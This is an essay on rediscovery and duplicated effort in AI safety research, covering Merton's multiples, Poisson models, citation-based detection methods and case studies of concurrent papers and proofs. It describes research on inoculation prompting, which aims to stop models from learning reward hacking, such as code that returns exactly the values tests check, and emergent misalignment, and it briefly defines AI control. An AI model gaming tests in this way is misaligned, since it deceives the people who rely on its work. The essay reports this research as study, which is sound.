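# Rediscovery and Duplicated Effort in AI Safety Research: How to Measure Them and What They Say About the Field

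## What is rediscovery, and why might it show how healthy a field is?

Rediscovery happens when researchers reach a result that somebody else has already published, without knowing of the earlier work. It is one form of what the sociologist Robert K. Merton called a *multiple*, a result that two or more people or teams reach independently. A result that only one person or team reaches is a *singleton*. Multiples are common. Merton (1963) put the recorded cases in the thousands in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, researchers often hear that others already knew their findings under another name, or that another group is working on the same project.

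In October 2025, two groups released papers on the same odd method, which they had developed independently. Both wanted to fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) without passing on the faults in the examples. For instance, a model learns to cheat if it is trained on programming solutions that cheat by returning exactly the values the tests check for. Tan and six co-authors (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, added a line to the training prompts that asked for the bad behaviour. When they removed the line after training, the models misbehaved less than models trained without it. Both groups think this works because training puts less pressure on a model to learn misbehaviour as a habit if it already misbehaves on request. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post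 that announced both papers, the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on one name and coordinated the release.

### Kinds of repetition

People call rediscovery "reinventing the wheel", but they also use the phrase for several things that have little in common with it. These cases differ in how long after the first result the second one came, how similar the two results are, and whether the later author knew about the first.

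| Kind | Timing | Likeness | Did the later author know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous discovery | About the same time, before either team could have read the other | Equivalent results | No |
| Rediscovery | After the earlier result came out, by months or by decades | Equivalent results | No, but they could have |
| Renaming | After the earlier idea came out | Same idea, new term | Sometimes |
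| Replication | After the earlier result came out | Same result, repeated on purpose to test it | Yes |
| Abandoned or unpublished work | Any time | Usually impossible to check | Often finds out partway |

In practice the table's cells are harder to fill in than they look, partly because timing can be ambiguous. Merton had in mind scientists who repeat a discovery that someone else made years before. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, observes that machine learning ideas now spread in months, because researchers post preprints (papers released before peer review) on the arXiv server. Tan's paper was posted there on 5 October 2025. A team that posted the same idea a week earlier is a simultaneous discoverer, and a team that started from scratch the following spring is a rediscoverer. A team that had finished its experiments and posted on 12 October is harder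 to classify, because it had a week in which it could have read Tan, but doing so would not have changed how it reached the idea. If forum posts count as publication, some pairs that look simultaneous from their paper dates also become rediscoveries.

It is even harder to judge whether two results are alike enough to form a multiple. They need not be identical, as long as the discoverers, or peers who know the subject, would accept them as equivalent. The October papers present equivalent methods, but their findings barely overlap. Tan's group tested the method on tasks such as teaching a model to answer in Spanish without also picking up a habit of writing in capitals, while Wichers and colleagues tested it on cheating in code and flattery in mathematics problems.

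The *Inoculation prompting* post lists three related pieces of work. One is a version by Azarbal and colleagues for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Another is a method by Chen and colleagues that changes the model's internal activity during training and leaves the prompt alone. The third is an earlier paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that training on narrowly bad examples such as insecure code can make a model behave badly in general. That paper had already shown that the effect does not appear when the training prompt asks for insecure code for educational purposes. All five results look like the same discovery if the idea is defined broadly ("ask for the fault in training and you get less of it later"), but under a narrow definition there may be no multiple here at all. The five are also not all independent, since Azarbal co-authored the work by Wichers and colleagues.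 Anyone who counts multiples has to decide beforehand how broadly to define an idea, because the count depends heavily on that choice.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a later author knew about the earlier work. A missing citation may mean that the author never saw it, or saw it and thought it irrelevant. Replication is easy to distinguish from reinvention because the author announces it. For example, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reruns and extends seven experimental setups, four from Tan and three from Wichers and colleagues, to test whether part of the effect arises because the model ties whatever it learns to the wording of the training prompt.

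Researchers may rename an idea with or without knowing the old term. Either way, a reader who searches for one name misses work that uses the other. The October groups avoided this by agreeing on a single name before release.

Finally, some work is never published. Merton pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem without solving it. In AI safety, some of this unpublished work is done inside companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from about 2022 firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules on what staff could publish, and quotes a former OpenAI employee who says the review process shaped which projects people would even begin. Beginners probably account for more of it. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* warns that newcomers pick projects from the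 same few lists, which can be out of date after six months, so several people may start on a question that someone else has already answered. If they notice in the second month and stop, there is no record of the time they lost.

*Duplicated effort* is any work on a question that others have answered or are answering, whether or not it leads to a publication. Being *scooped* is the narrower case in which another team publishes the same result first.

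### AI safety and where its results appear

How often a field repeats its own work depends partly on what counts as part of the field, and AI safety has no agreed boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They argue that, in practice, many researchers and organisations use the term only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects who collaborates with whom and what researchers expect their colleagues to have read.

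How widely AI safety is defined also changes what a repeat means. Suppose a group that worries about future systems rediscovers something that fairness researchers published five years earlier. If the definition includes fairness research, AI safety researchers have forgotten their own field's work. If it doesn't, they have overlooked work in a neighbouring field, which is more forgivable and calls for a different remedy.

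AI safety research is done by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, university groups, and independent researchers. People move between these groups and work across them. For example, people from Anthropic, Redwood Research, the research centre Constellation, and two training programmes for newer researchers wrote the Wichers paper.

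Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. The total is the sum of estimates for each organisation, some of them little better than guesses based on staff pages. It is more likely too low than too high, because it can leave out company employees who spend only part of their time on safety.

AI safety results come out in several places. Many appear first on arXiv, and some go on to large peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences. Others appear on company websites, or on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. The October papers used at least three of these routes: Tan's appeared on arXiv, Wichers and colleagues posted a summary on Anthropic's research blog, and the joint announcement appeared on LessWrong.

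This spread makes repetition harder to measure. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, not the existential risks that dominate recent public discussion. They also note that preprint servers are often the first outlet for AI safety research and that the two forums are central for some communities, so a review of journals and conference proceedings misses much of the field.

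Conference papers are nonetheless growing fast. At the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of those accepted, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so these counts are approximate. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable full text, only about 150 had a detectable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most conference papers on safety now seem to come from people outside the group that built the field, who may or may not read its forums and so could repeat work published there. Some topics also hardly reach the conferences. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, accounts for only nine papers in eight years, so someone who searched only the proceedings would conclude that almost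 nobody had worked on it.

### What a rate could reveal, and why it is hard to read

People have long seen repeated research as a sign that something is wrong. In 1828, as Merton recounts, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained that without an official inventory of discoveries, isolated scientists risked daily repeating experiments that others had already done. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalled that one stated goal of the Science Citation Index, the database he founded to record which papers cite which, was to prevent or identify "unwitting duplication" of discoveries. On this view, a rediscovery means that scientists have failed to keep track of earlier work. Merton compared the first announcement to a signal that gets lost in the noise of a very large information system, so that someone has to send it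 again.

Merton also gave eight reasons for studying multiples systematically, the fourth being that researchers could compare the rate of multiples and the types of rediscovery across sciences. Similar rates in, say, psychology and physics would suggest that their practitioners really work in similar ways, whatever the textbooks on method prescribe, while different rates would suggest something distinctive in how each science relates to its social surroundings.

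That is a proposal to compare fields, and Merton did not offer the rate as a grade. To get from "these two fields differ" to "this one is in worse health" takes a further argument about what makes the rate go up and down. A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Call the *rediscovery rate* r: the share of results in a stated sample that had already appeared elsewhere, unknown to their authors. If every result gets written up, then

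r = p × m

where p is the share of results for which an earlier published version exists, and m is the share of those cases in which the authors missed it. What people usually mean by a field's memory is m. What a survey of papers delivers is r.

Two fields can have the same r even if authors in one miss six times as large a share of precedents as authors in the other. In a hypothetical crowded field whose members read widely, six results in ten have a precedent and authors miss one precedent in ten, so r is 6%. In a hypothetical sparse field whose members read almost nothing, only one result in ten has a precedent, but authors miss six precedents in ten, so r is also 6%.

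A high p isn't necessarily a bad sign either. It can mean that many capable people have worked on the same important problem, and Merton argued that some redundancy of this kind is useful to science. In the October case, for example, researchers from the two groups used the discussion under the *Inoculation prompting* post to compare results on training data made up of half good and half bad examples. A general instruction to misbehave had worked poorly on such a mixture for Tan's group, but something similar had worked well for Wichers's group in a different setting. This disagreement would have taken longer to surface if only one group had been working on the problem.

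Low rates of rediscovery also mislead. The favourable interpretation is that news travels fast and people stop when they hear that someone else has finished. Merton leaned towards a strong version of this idea. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. If that is right, good communications will stop many duplicate efforts before they finish and make a field look more original than it is.

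A low observed rate may also have a less comforting explanation, which is that the field is isolated. A repeat can be counted only if a person or program has read both versions and noticed it. Suppose 60% of the results in a closed-off field have precedents, and its authors miss 60% of those. The true rediscovery rate is 36%, but if outsiders spot only one case in six, the observed rate is again 6%.

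Preprints also make rediscovery harder to measure. Huang looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and detected far fewer than earlier work had found in physics, possibly because preprints appear fast enough for one parallel paper to cite another. In the October papers, for example, Wichers and colleagues cite Tan and state that the two projects ran concurrently, but a program that reads only reference lists would classify their paper as a follow-up to Tan's. Limits in the data may also have lowered the count. Huang kept only citations from one ICLR paper to another and could match just 77% of the papers to a citation record, so the method could not detect a parallel paper that appeared at another conference or only on a forum.

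So the rate of rediscovery alone is a poor measure of a field's health. The mix of types, which Merton also wanted to compare, is more promising. A run of simultaneous discoveries suggests that many researchers are working on the same problems. Rediscoveries of ten-year-old results suggest that researchers don't know the field's earlier work, and frequent renaming suggests that neighbouring groups don't share a vocabulary. A handful of cases isn't enough to support any of these inferences.

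No published study has measured the rate of rediscovery in AI safety. The available evidence consists of documented cases, indirect indicators such as who cites whom, and rates that researchers have measured in other sciences. Even a long list of cases does not establish a rate. The open questions are whether this evidence, taken together, shows that AI safety repeats known results more often than other fields did when they were young, and whether any excess comes from the field failing to keep track of earlier results or from many people working on the same urgent problem.

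## Why do separate researchers arrive at the same result?

The oldest explanation is that a discovery becomes possible once the knowledge and tools it depends on exist, so anyone working on the problem at that time has a good chance of making it. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued for this in *The Superorganic* (1917), using heredity as one of his examples. Gregor Mendel published his laws in 1866 and hardly anyone noticed, but in 1900 three botanists reported the same laws within a few months of each other. The case involves both rediscovery of Mendel's work and simultaneous discovery among the three botanists.

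*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. Merton credited this list with establishing in sociology the hypothesis that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once its prerequisites have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, either because society needs an answer or because the science itself has led them there. He added that the hypothesis fits its own history, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all come upon it, and Francis Bacon had set down some of its ingredients about 350 years before Merton wrote.

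This account explains timing well, but it explains less well why one result has two discoverers, another has six, and a great many have only one. Merton hypothesized that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, are the exception, and that many of them would have been multiples if news of the first discovery hadn't stopped others from finishing the same work. This is plausible but hard to refute, because a defender can always suppose that an unknown second person was about to make the discovery.

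### The chance account

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that separate researchers could arrive at the same result by chance, even if the result wasn't inevitable. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. By chance, some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none.

The mathematics behind this picture is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. It takes four steps:

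1. Suppose N researchers could find a given result, and each has the same small chance q of doing so, whatever the others do. The average number of discoverers is then m = N × q. (This m is a number of people, unlike the m in r = p × m, which is the share of precedents that authors miss.)
2. The chance that nobody finds the result is about e^(−m), where e is roughly 2.718.
3. The chance that exactly one person finds it is m·e^(−m). For exactly k people it is m^k·e^(−m)/k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.
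4. A result gets found with probability 1 − e^(−m). Taking away the singletons and dividing by this number gives the share of found results that are multiples: 1 − m·e^(−m)/(1 − e^(−m)).

| Average discoverers per result (m) | Never found | Found once | Found by two or more | Multiples as a share of found results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 10% |
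| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

When m is small, the share of multiples is about half of m, so doubling the number of researchers per problem nearly doubles that share. Going from m = 0.2 to m = 0.4 raises it from 10% to 19%, even if everyone reads as carefully as before. A rising share of multiples is therefore evidence of declining scholarship only if the number of researchers per problem has stayed the same.

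The share of multiples can rise even if the field doesn't grow. Suppose there are ten equally hard problems and enough researchers to give each an m of 0.2. If the researchers all work on just two of the problems, m rises to 1 for those two, and the share of multiples rises from 10% to 42%. The number of problems the group can expect to solve also falls, from about 1.8 to about 1.3. Newcomers to AI safety who pick projects from the same few lists could produce this effect even if they all searched the literature thoroughly.

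### How well chance fits the historical lists

In a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Merton sorted 264 multiples by the number of discoverers. Price compared those counts with a Poisson model that has a mean of one discoverer per possible result (m = 1). For 1,000 possible results, the model gives about 264 multiples, so its counts can be compared directly with Merton's.

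| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson model, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The Poisson distribution matches the lists closely up to four discoverers and poorly after that. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that he took a closer look in 1978 at Ogburn and Thomas's list as well as Merton's. He found that the distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many people independently made each discovery. He concluded that luck plays too large a part for either the inevitability theory or the "great genius" theory to hold. The model also implies that people miss a large share of the results they could have found, which is hard to reconcile with the view that discoveries are inevitable.

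In 1979 Simonton compared chance, genius and *zeitgeist* (the spirit of the age, roughly Kroeber's view) as explanations for multiple discoveries, using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. In four tests, he examined the distribution of the number of discoverers, both overall and within disciplines, and whether more eminent scientists took part in more multiples or reached results first. Chance did best, followed by zeitgeist. He then combined parts of all three theories in one probabilistic account.

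These fits are weaker evidence than they look. The lists contain no singletons or undiscovered results, so the model estimates both from the relative numbers of pairs, triplets and so on. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to pairs is m/3. Merton's 51 triplets and 179 pairs give an m of about 0.85 and a multiple rate of 37%. But Simonton suspected that the lists leave out many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, and the lists can't show how many are missing. If historians had missed half of the pairs, the true ratio would be 51 to 358, m would be about 0.43, and the rate would fall to 20%.

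Merton's list contains more large multiples than a single value of m would predict, which suggests that m varies between problems. A few famous questions attract many capable people at once, while most attract almost nobody. This brings the chance account closer to the one it was supposed to replace, because prerequisites and attention determine how large m is for a given problem in a given year, and luck determines who succeeds.

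### Whether the listed discoveries are the same

These calculations all treat each multiple as one result that several people found, an assumption critics have long doubted. The management scholar Michaël Bikard writes in *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge) that later scholars harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what makes two ideas the same.

The classic case is the conservation of energy. Four scientists (Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz) announced versions of it between 1842 and 1847, and others came close. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that they had not all discovered the same thing. They started from different problems and published different ideas, which look like a single theory only to someone who already knows how they were later combined. Kuhn still thought the clustering needed explaining, and he pointed to recent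 experiments that converted one kind of power into another, widespread interest in engines, and *Naturphilosophie*, a German school of thought that looked for one force behind all natural phenomena. His criticism is therefore compatible with a version of the prerequisites account in which shared conditions lead researchers to related ideas rather than identical ones.

The economist Jacob Schmookler made a similar complaint about inventions in 1966. Ogburn and Thomas had grouped inventions by general type, so two people who built quite different steamboats could count as having invented the same thing. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, studied steam turbines and water wheels in 1978 and found that inventors who had supposedly invented the same thing had arrived at different designs.

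How broadly a historian defines a discovery can change the rate of multiples more than any plausible change in reading habits. Suppose four narrow results each have an m of 0.2, so that 10% of those found are multiples. If the historian counts all four as one broad discovery, its m is 0.8 and the expected share is 35%, even though the researchers have done the same work.

### News that stops the search

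The plain Poisson model also assumes that a discovery has no effect on anyone still looking. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner dropped this assumption in 1983. In their model, each discovery lowers the chance that someone else will make it again, because people hear of it and move on. The model therefore accounts for Merton's forestalled multiples, and the number of multiples depends on how well scientists communicate.

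The longer news of a solution takes to spread, the more likely it is that someone else will solve the same problem. In a simplified model, researchers who never heard of each other's solutions would solve a given problem once every ten years on average. If news of the first solution takes two years to reach the others, who then all stop working on the problem, the chance that at least one more person solves it in that time is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If the news takes one month, the chance is under 1%.

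Suppose a problem is so crowded that solutions would come once a month on average. If news of the first solution takes a month to spread, the chance of a multiple is 63%. This chance depends on how fast news travels compared with how fast people solve the problem, so preprints lower the rate of multiples and crowding raises it. If news and solutions both sped up by the same factor, the rate would not change.

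Since people who stop have still lost the time they spent, better communication may reduce multiples by more than it reduces duplicated effort.

Merton's list doesn't clearly support this model. If news of a discovery reliably stopped others from repeating it, large multiples should be rarer than in the plain Poisson model, but his list has more of them. Slow communication in earlier centuries and the few problems that very many researchers worked on could each explain some of the surplus.

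### Repeats that come years later

The models so far deal mainly with people who search during the same period. Rediscovery needs a slightly different model because the earlier result is already available. Such a model could, for example, multiply the number of people who take up the solved problem each year by the chance that each misses the earlier result.

Suppose six people a year take up a problem that has already been solved, and each has a 10% chance of missing the earlier work. Over a decade, six people on average will start without knowing the answer. In a smaller field, where one person a year takes up the problem and has a 40% chance of missing the earlier work, the average is four. The larger field duplicates more effort even though its researchers are more likely to know the earlier work. If half of the people who miss it finish, the larger field also produces more rediscoveries,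 three compared with two.

Neither number stays constant. The chance of missing a result falls when the result enters a textbook and rises when a new term replaces the old one. Mendel's laws fit the illustration reasonably well. For decades few people worked on the question in his way, so nobody rediscovered the laws in his neglected paper. By 1900 several people were working that way and the paper was still easy to miss, so the laws were rediscovered.

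A field that attracts many new people will therefore see more rediscoveries even if each newcomer reads as widely as the last.

### Two pairs from 2026

On two occasions in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each solved the same open problem and published within a day of each other. These pairs make good tests because theorems are easier to compare than inventions such as the steamboat, and because one pair has a discovery date as well as a publication date.

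The earlier pair concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero, so the time required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

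Stefan Szeider records in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's paper went online at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of the 26th in California. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the same order in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. The company describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. If the date is right, Claude had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced its result, and OpenAI made that announcement before Anthropic's paper was available. Neither company could have read the other's work before finding the algorithm, so this was a simultaneous discovery.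 However, the date rests on Anthropic's word, and it doesn't rule out rumours passing between the companies.

The two results refute the hypothesis equally well, because both algorithms solve 3-SAT faster than it allows. Both also count the solutions. OpenAI's paper covers a wider family of problems, k-SAT for every fixed k, with a running time of roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), according to Computational Complexity.

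Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later John Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, was still writing about simplification. Counting proofs would give at least four, but O'Donnell and Kintali were building on the news. Once the result was out, others stopped looking for it and worked on improving it, roughly as Brannigan and Wanner would expect.

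The November pair concerns VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant from the late 1970s. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the permanent has no minus signs. Computing the determinant of an n × n grid takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent takes more than any fixed power.

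Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof that VP≠VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later that day. A Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), puts the gap at about four hours. Anthropic proved that the number of operations is at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω allows for a constant factor. OpenAI proved a smaller bound, exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), but either bound is enough to prove the conjecture.

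The evidence of independence is weaker here because neither account gives a date of discovery. On a first reading, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, since both proofs use a kind of compression and finish with diagonalization, an old method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 reports that the proofs differ at some key steps. OpenAI's paper also proves a weaker bound, which is evidence against copying because anyone working from Anthropic's proof could have matched its stronger one. The two proofs are probably independent, but the four-hour gap is weak evidence of when either company found its proof, since a company with a finished result has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does.

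A model in which discoveries arrive by chance at a constant rate fits the timing badly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for about 27 years. If refutations arrived at random about once every 27 years, the chance of a second within ten days of the first would be about 1 in 1,000. The rate had evidently jumped, and the obvious reason is that both companies now had models capable of such proofs. This fits the explanations given by Kroeber and by Ogburn and Thomas, with a capable model as the missing prerequisite.

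The models' searches were also less independent than the Poisson calculation assumes. Both models presumably learned from much the same published mathematics, and Anthropic's paper alone lists 92 references. This makes them more likely to be able to solve the same problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it had given its AI. Suppose two companies each solve a tenth of the same list. If their successes are unrelated, they solve 1% of the problems in common and 19% between them, so about 5% of the solved problems are multiples. If the same tenth is easiest for both, every solved problem is a multiple.

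The truth probably lies in between, but two pairs can't show where, since they were noticed because they were pairs. An estimate would require knowing how many of the 372 problems Anthropic had also solved, including any it never announced.

A better literature search could not have prevented the duplication in the October pair, because there was nothing published to find. Anthropic could have spared OpenAI some work only by publishing between 16 October and the announcement ten days later. Even that might have been too late, because the file name of OpenAI's preprint is dated 25 October.

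## How can rediscovery be detected in a body of papers?

The two pairs of proofs from 2026 were easy to notice, but most repeated results get less publicity, so counting them requires a way to pick likely pairs out of thousands or millions of papers. Researchers have tried using citations, new words and the meaning of texts, and have also asked scientists directly. These methods find different cases. Those that use citations are good at finding two teams who share the credit, but often miss an old result that nobody remembers.

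### Papers that others cite together

When two teams make the same discovery, later scientists often cite both inside one pair of parentheses. The sociologist Susan Cozzens documented this habit for the discovery of the opiate receptor, the molecule morphine acts on. Scientists credit that discovery to four teams. The people she interviewed considered proper citation a moral obligation.

In *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Bikard (2013) based an automatic search on this habit. He began with 42,106 articles published between 2000 and 2010 in 15 leading journals, most of them biomedical. He took every pair of papers that appeared together in at least one of these articles' reference lists, which bibliometricians call *co-citation*, and then discarded pairs in stages.

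| Condition | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Cited together at least once | 17,050,914 |
| Published no more than one calendar year apart | 3,838,265 |
| No author in common | 3,540,463 |
| Each cited by at least five articles in the sample | 449,417 |
| Overlap in citations above 50% | 2,320 |
| Text available for at least three articles that cite both | 1,825 |
| Side by side in every article that cites both | 720 |

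The overlap is the Jaccard index,

J = c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of articles that cite each paper, and c is the number that cite both. If 60 articles cite one paper, 50 cite the other and 40 cite both, J is 40/70, or 57%, and the pair stays in. The average for the 449,417 pairs was 7.3%. The 720 pairs that survived every stage represent 578 discoveries, because some discoveries involved three or more teams.

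Bikard tested the result in three ways. The date rule allowed gaps of almost two years, but the twins came out only 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 of the 720 pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, ranks papers by the similarity of their text, and it placed the two papers right next to each other in 42% of the pairs that could be checked. He also asked ten randomly chosen discoverers to describe how they made their discovery. Nine mentioned the rival paper before he brought it up, and the tenth, when asked about it, said the other team had stolen the idea.

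That last answer points to a gap in the method. Shared credit shows that later scientists accept both teams' claims, but those scientists may be wrong about whether the teams worked independently. The pairs otherwise held up well when Bikard and the economist Matt Marx later hired ten postdoctoral researchers to review dozens of them by hand. The reviewers reported no false positives.

None of these checks measures how many real multiples the search missed. Bikard expected to miss many, because he wanted a reliable list more than a complete one. In Cozzens's case, 269 of the 510 articles that cited any of the opiate receptor teams cited only one. The other 47% cited more than one, slightly below the share Bikard required, so his rule could have excluded the case that inspired the method.

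Bikard (2020) released a much larger list in *Idea twins*, with 10,927 pairs of papers from PubMed. He explains in INSEAD Knowledge that users can set their own standard for what counts as a twin, using four measures of similarity provided for each pair: how often others cite the two papers together, how similar the texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

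The larger list still doesn't give a rate, because it is unclear how many of PubMed's roughly 29.3 million papers met the conditions for inclusion. As Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three of the articles citing both papers in a pair had to have their full text available. The need for full text is a serious obstacle outside open-access fields. When other researchers extended the method to the whole Web of Science, a general index of journals, they could download only about 280,000 of the 1.2 million articles that cited both papers in a candidate pair.

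The date rule also keeps the search from returning large numbers of merely related papers. Colavizza, Boyack and colleagues (2017), in *The Closer the Better*, compared pairs of papers cited by four journals in different fields. The closer together two papers were cited in the text, the more similar their wording and references were. But even two papers cited in the same bracket had typically come out three or four years apart, which suggests that most such pairs are related work and not the same discovery. However, the rule also excludes every rediscovery that came more than two years after the original.

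Co-citation analysis is itself a multiple, since Henry Small in the United States and Irina Marshakova in Russia introduced it independently in 1973. In *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018) asked Small where his idea had come from. He had been documenting the history of nuclear physics at a library in New York, and had started pairing up authors, subject headings and references to work out who had mattered in the 1920s and 1930s. He told them that his paper's references, which are mostly to information science, don't fully show where the idea came from. A reference list can therefore be an incomplete guide to what an author knew.

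### Positions in the citation network

Co-citation counts depend on individual articles that cite both papers, but *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn) uses the wider network of citations. Kim and colleagues set out to improve the *disruption index*, which measures how far a paper shifts later research away from earlier work. The index rises when later articles cite the paper without citing its references, and falls when they cite both.

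This index can give twin papers opposite scores. Suppose two teams publish the same breakthrough, the second team adds a citation to the first team's paper, and every later article cites both papers and nothing older. The first paper gets the highest possible score, 1. The added citation alone makes the second paper look like a minor follow-up. It gets the lowest possible score, −1, because every article that cites it also cites one of its references.

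Kim and colleagues' program avoids this by learning two embeddings for each paper. An embedding is a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar items close together. The "past" embedding represents the research that the paper builds on, and the "future" embedding represents the research that builds on the paper. If the two are far apart, the paper was disruptive. If two papers have nearly the same future embedding, they led to the same later research, which makes them candidates for a simultaneous discovery. Because the program counts indirect links as well as direct ones, one citation between the two papers hardly matters.

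The search flagged 18,417 papers. Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited ones by hand and judged that 64 reported simultaneous discoveries, but that only 34 of those were independent. R&D World reports that the 80 came from a collection of American Physical Society publications, but counts them as pairs rather than papers.

A multiple requires independent discovery, so the method was right in 34 of 80 cases, or 43%. The errors probably arose because a discovery often takes up several papers. If one group or two groups in close contact publish the parts separately, those parts will lead to the same later research, just as twins do. The 43% may not hold for the rest of the 18,417, since experts can more easily reconstruct what happened with a famous paper than with an obscure one.

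### New words

A different approach ignores how others cite a paper and looks at its vocabulary. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, studied a field that applies evolutionary biology to health. They collected 6,456 papers by people who had joined the field's directory or contributed to its textbooks, and then worked in four steps:

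1. For each paper, they picked out keywords, meaning words that appeared far more often than in ordinary American English.
2. They listed every keyword from papers published between 1991 and 2006.
3. For each year from 2007 to 2011, they looked for keywords that were not yet on the list, adding each year's words to it as they went.
4. They kept the new words that lasted, and looked for those that more than one paper had introduced in the same year.

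Clancy reports that 3,488 new keywords appeared again in a later year, and that 197 of these (5.6%) were each introduced by more than one paper in the same year. He thinks this overestimates independent discovery, because it includes cases where the same author used a new keyword in two papers.

Painter and colleagues then applied a stricter rule, which required a word to recur in every later year. Only five words passed: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. They had entered the field through 22 papers. Papers counted as independent if they shared no authors and did not cite each other, which left 19 independent entries. The number fell by three because one research group had written four of the six papers that introduced "epigenome", and those four counted as one entry.

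All five words were already in use elsewhere in science. Painter and colleagues say they were measuring when an idea entered evolutionary medicine, not when somebody first had it. A different choice of papers would give different "new" words. The papers that share a word may also have little else in common. Those that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 can hardly be called one discovery, since they include studies of liver disease, lung development in rats and metabolic problems among Samoans.

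For AI safety, the method's greater weakness is renaming. If two teams give the same idea different names, each name has one source, so the method records two singletons. The method could still help date when AI safety researchers borrowed a term from an older field, which is useful when someone claims that those researchers reinvented the idea.

### One meaning under several names

Psychologists have worried about renaming for a century, because their questionnaires measure traits that nobody can observe directly. They use *jangle fallacy* for the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names, and *jingle fallacy* for treating two things as one because they share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives *grit* and *conscientiousness* as an example of the jangle fallacy.

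Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched for both fallacies automatically. They used a public collection of 4,452 questionnaire statements, which psychologists had grouped into 459 scales with 277 distinct labels. They fine-tuned a language model on 200,000 pairs of such statements and used it to embed each statement and each label. They then averaged the embeddings of the statements in each scale to represent its content. This let them compare any two scales both by content and by name. Similar content under dissimilar names suggests a jangle fallacy, and dissimilar content under similar names suggests a jingle fallacy.

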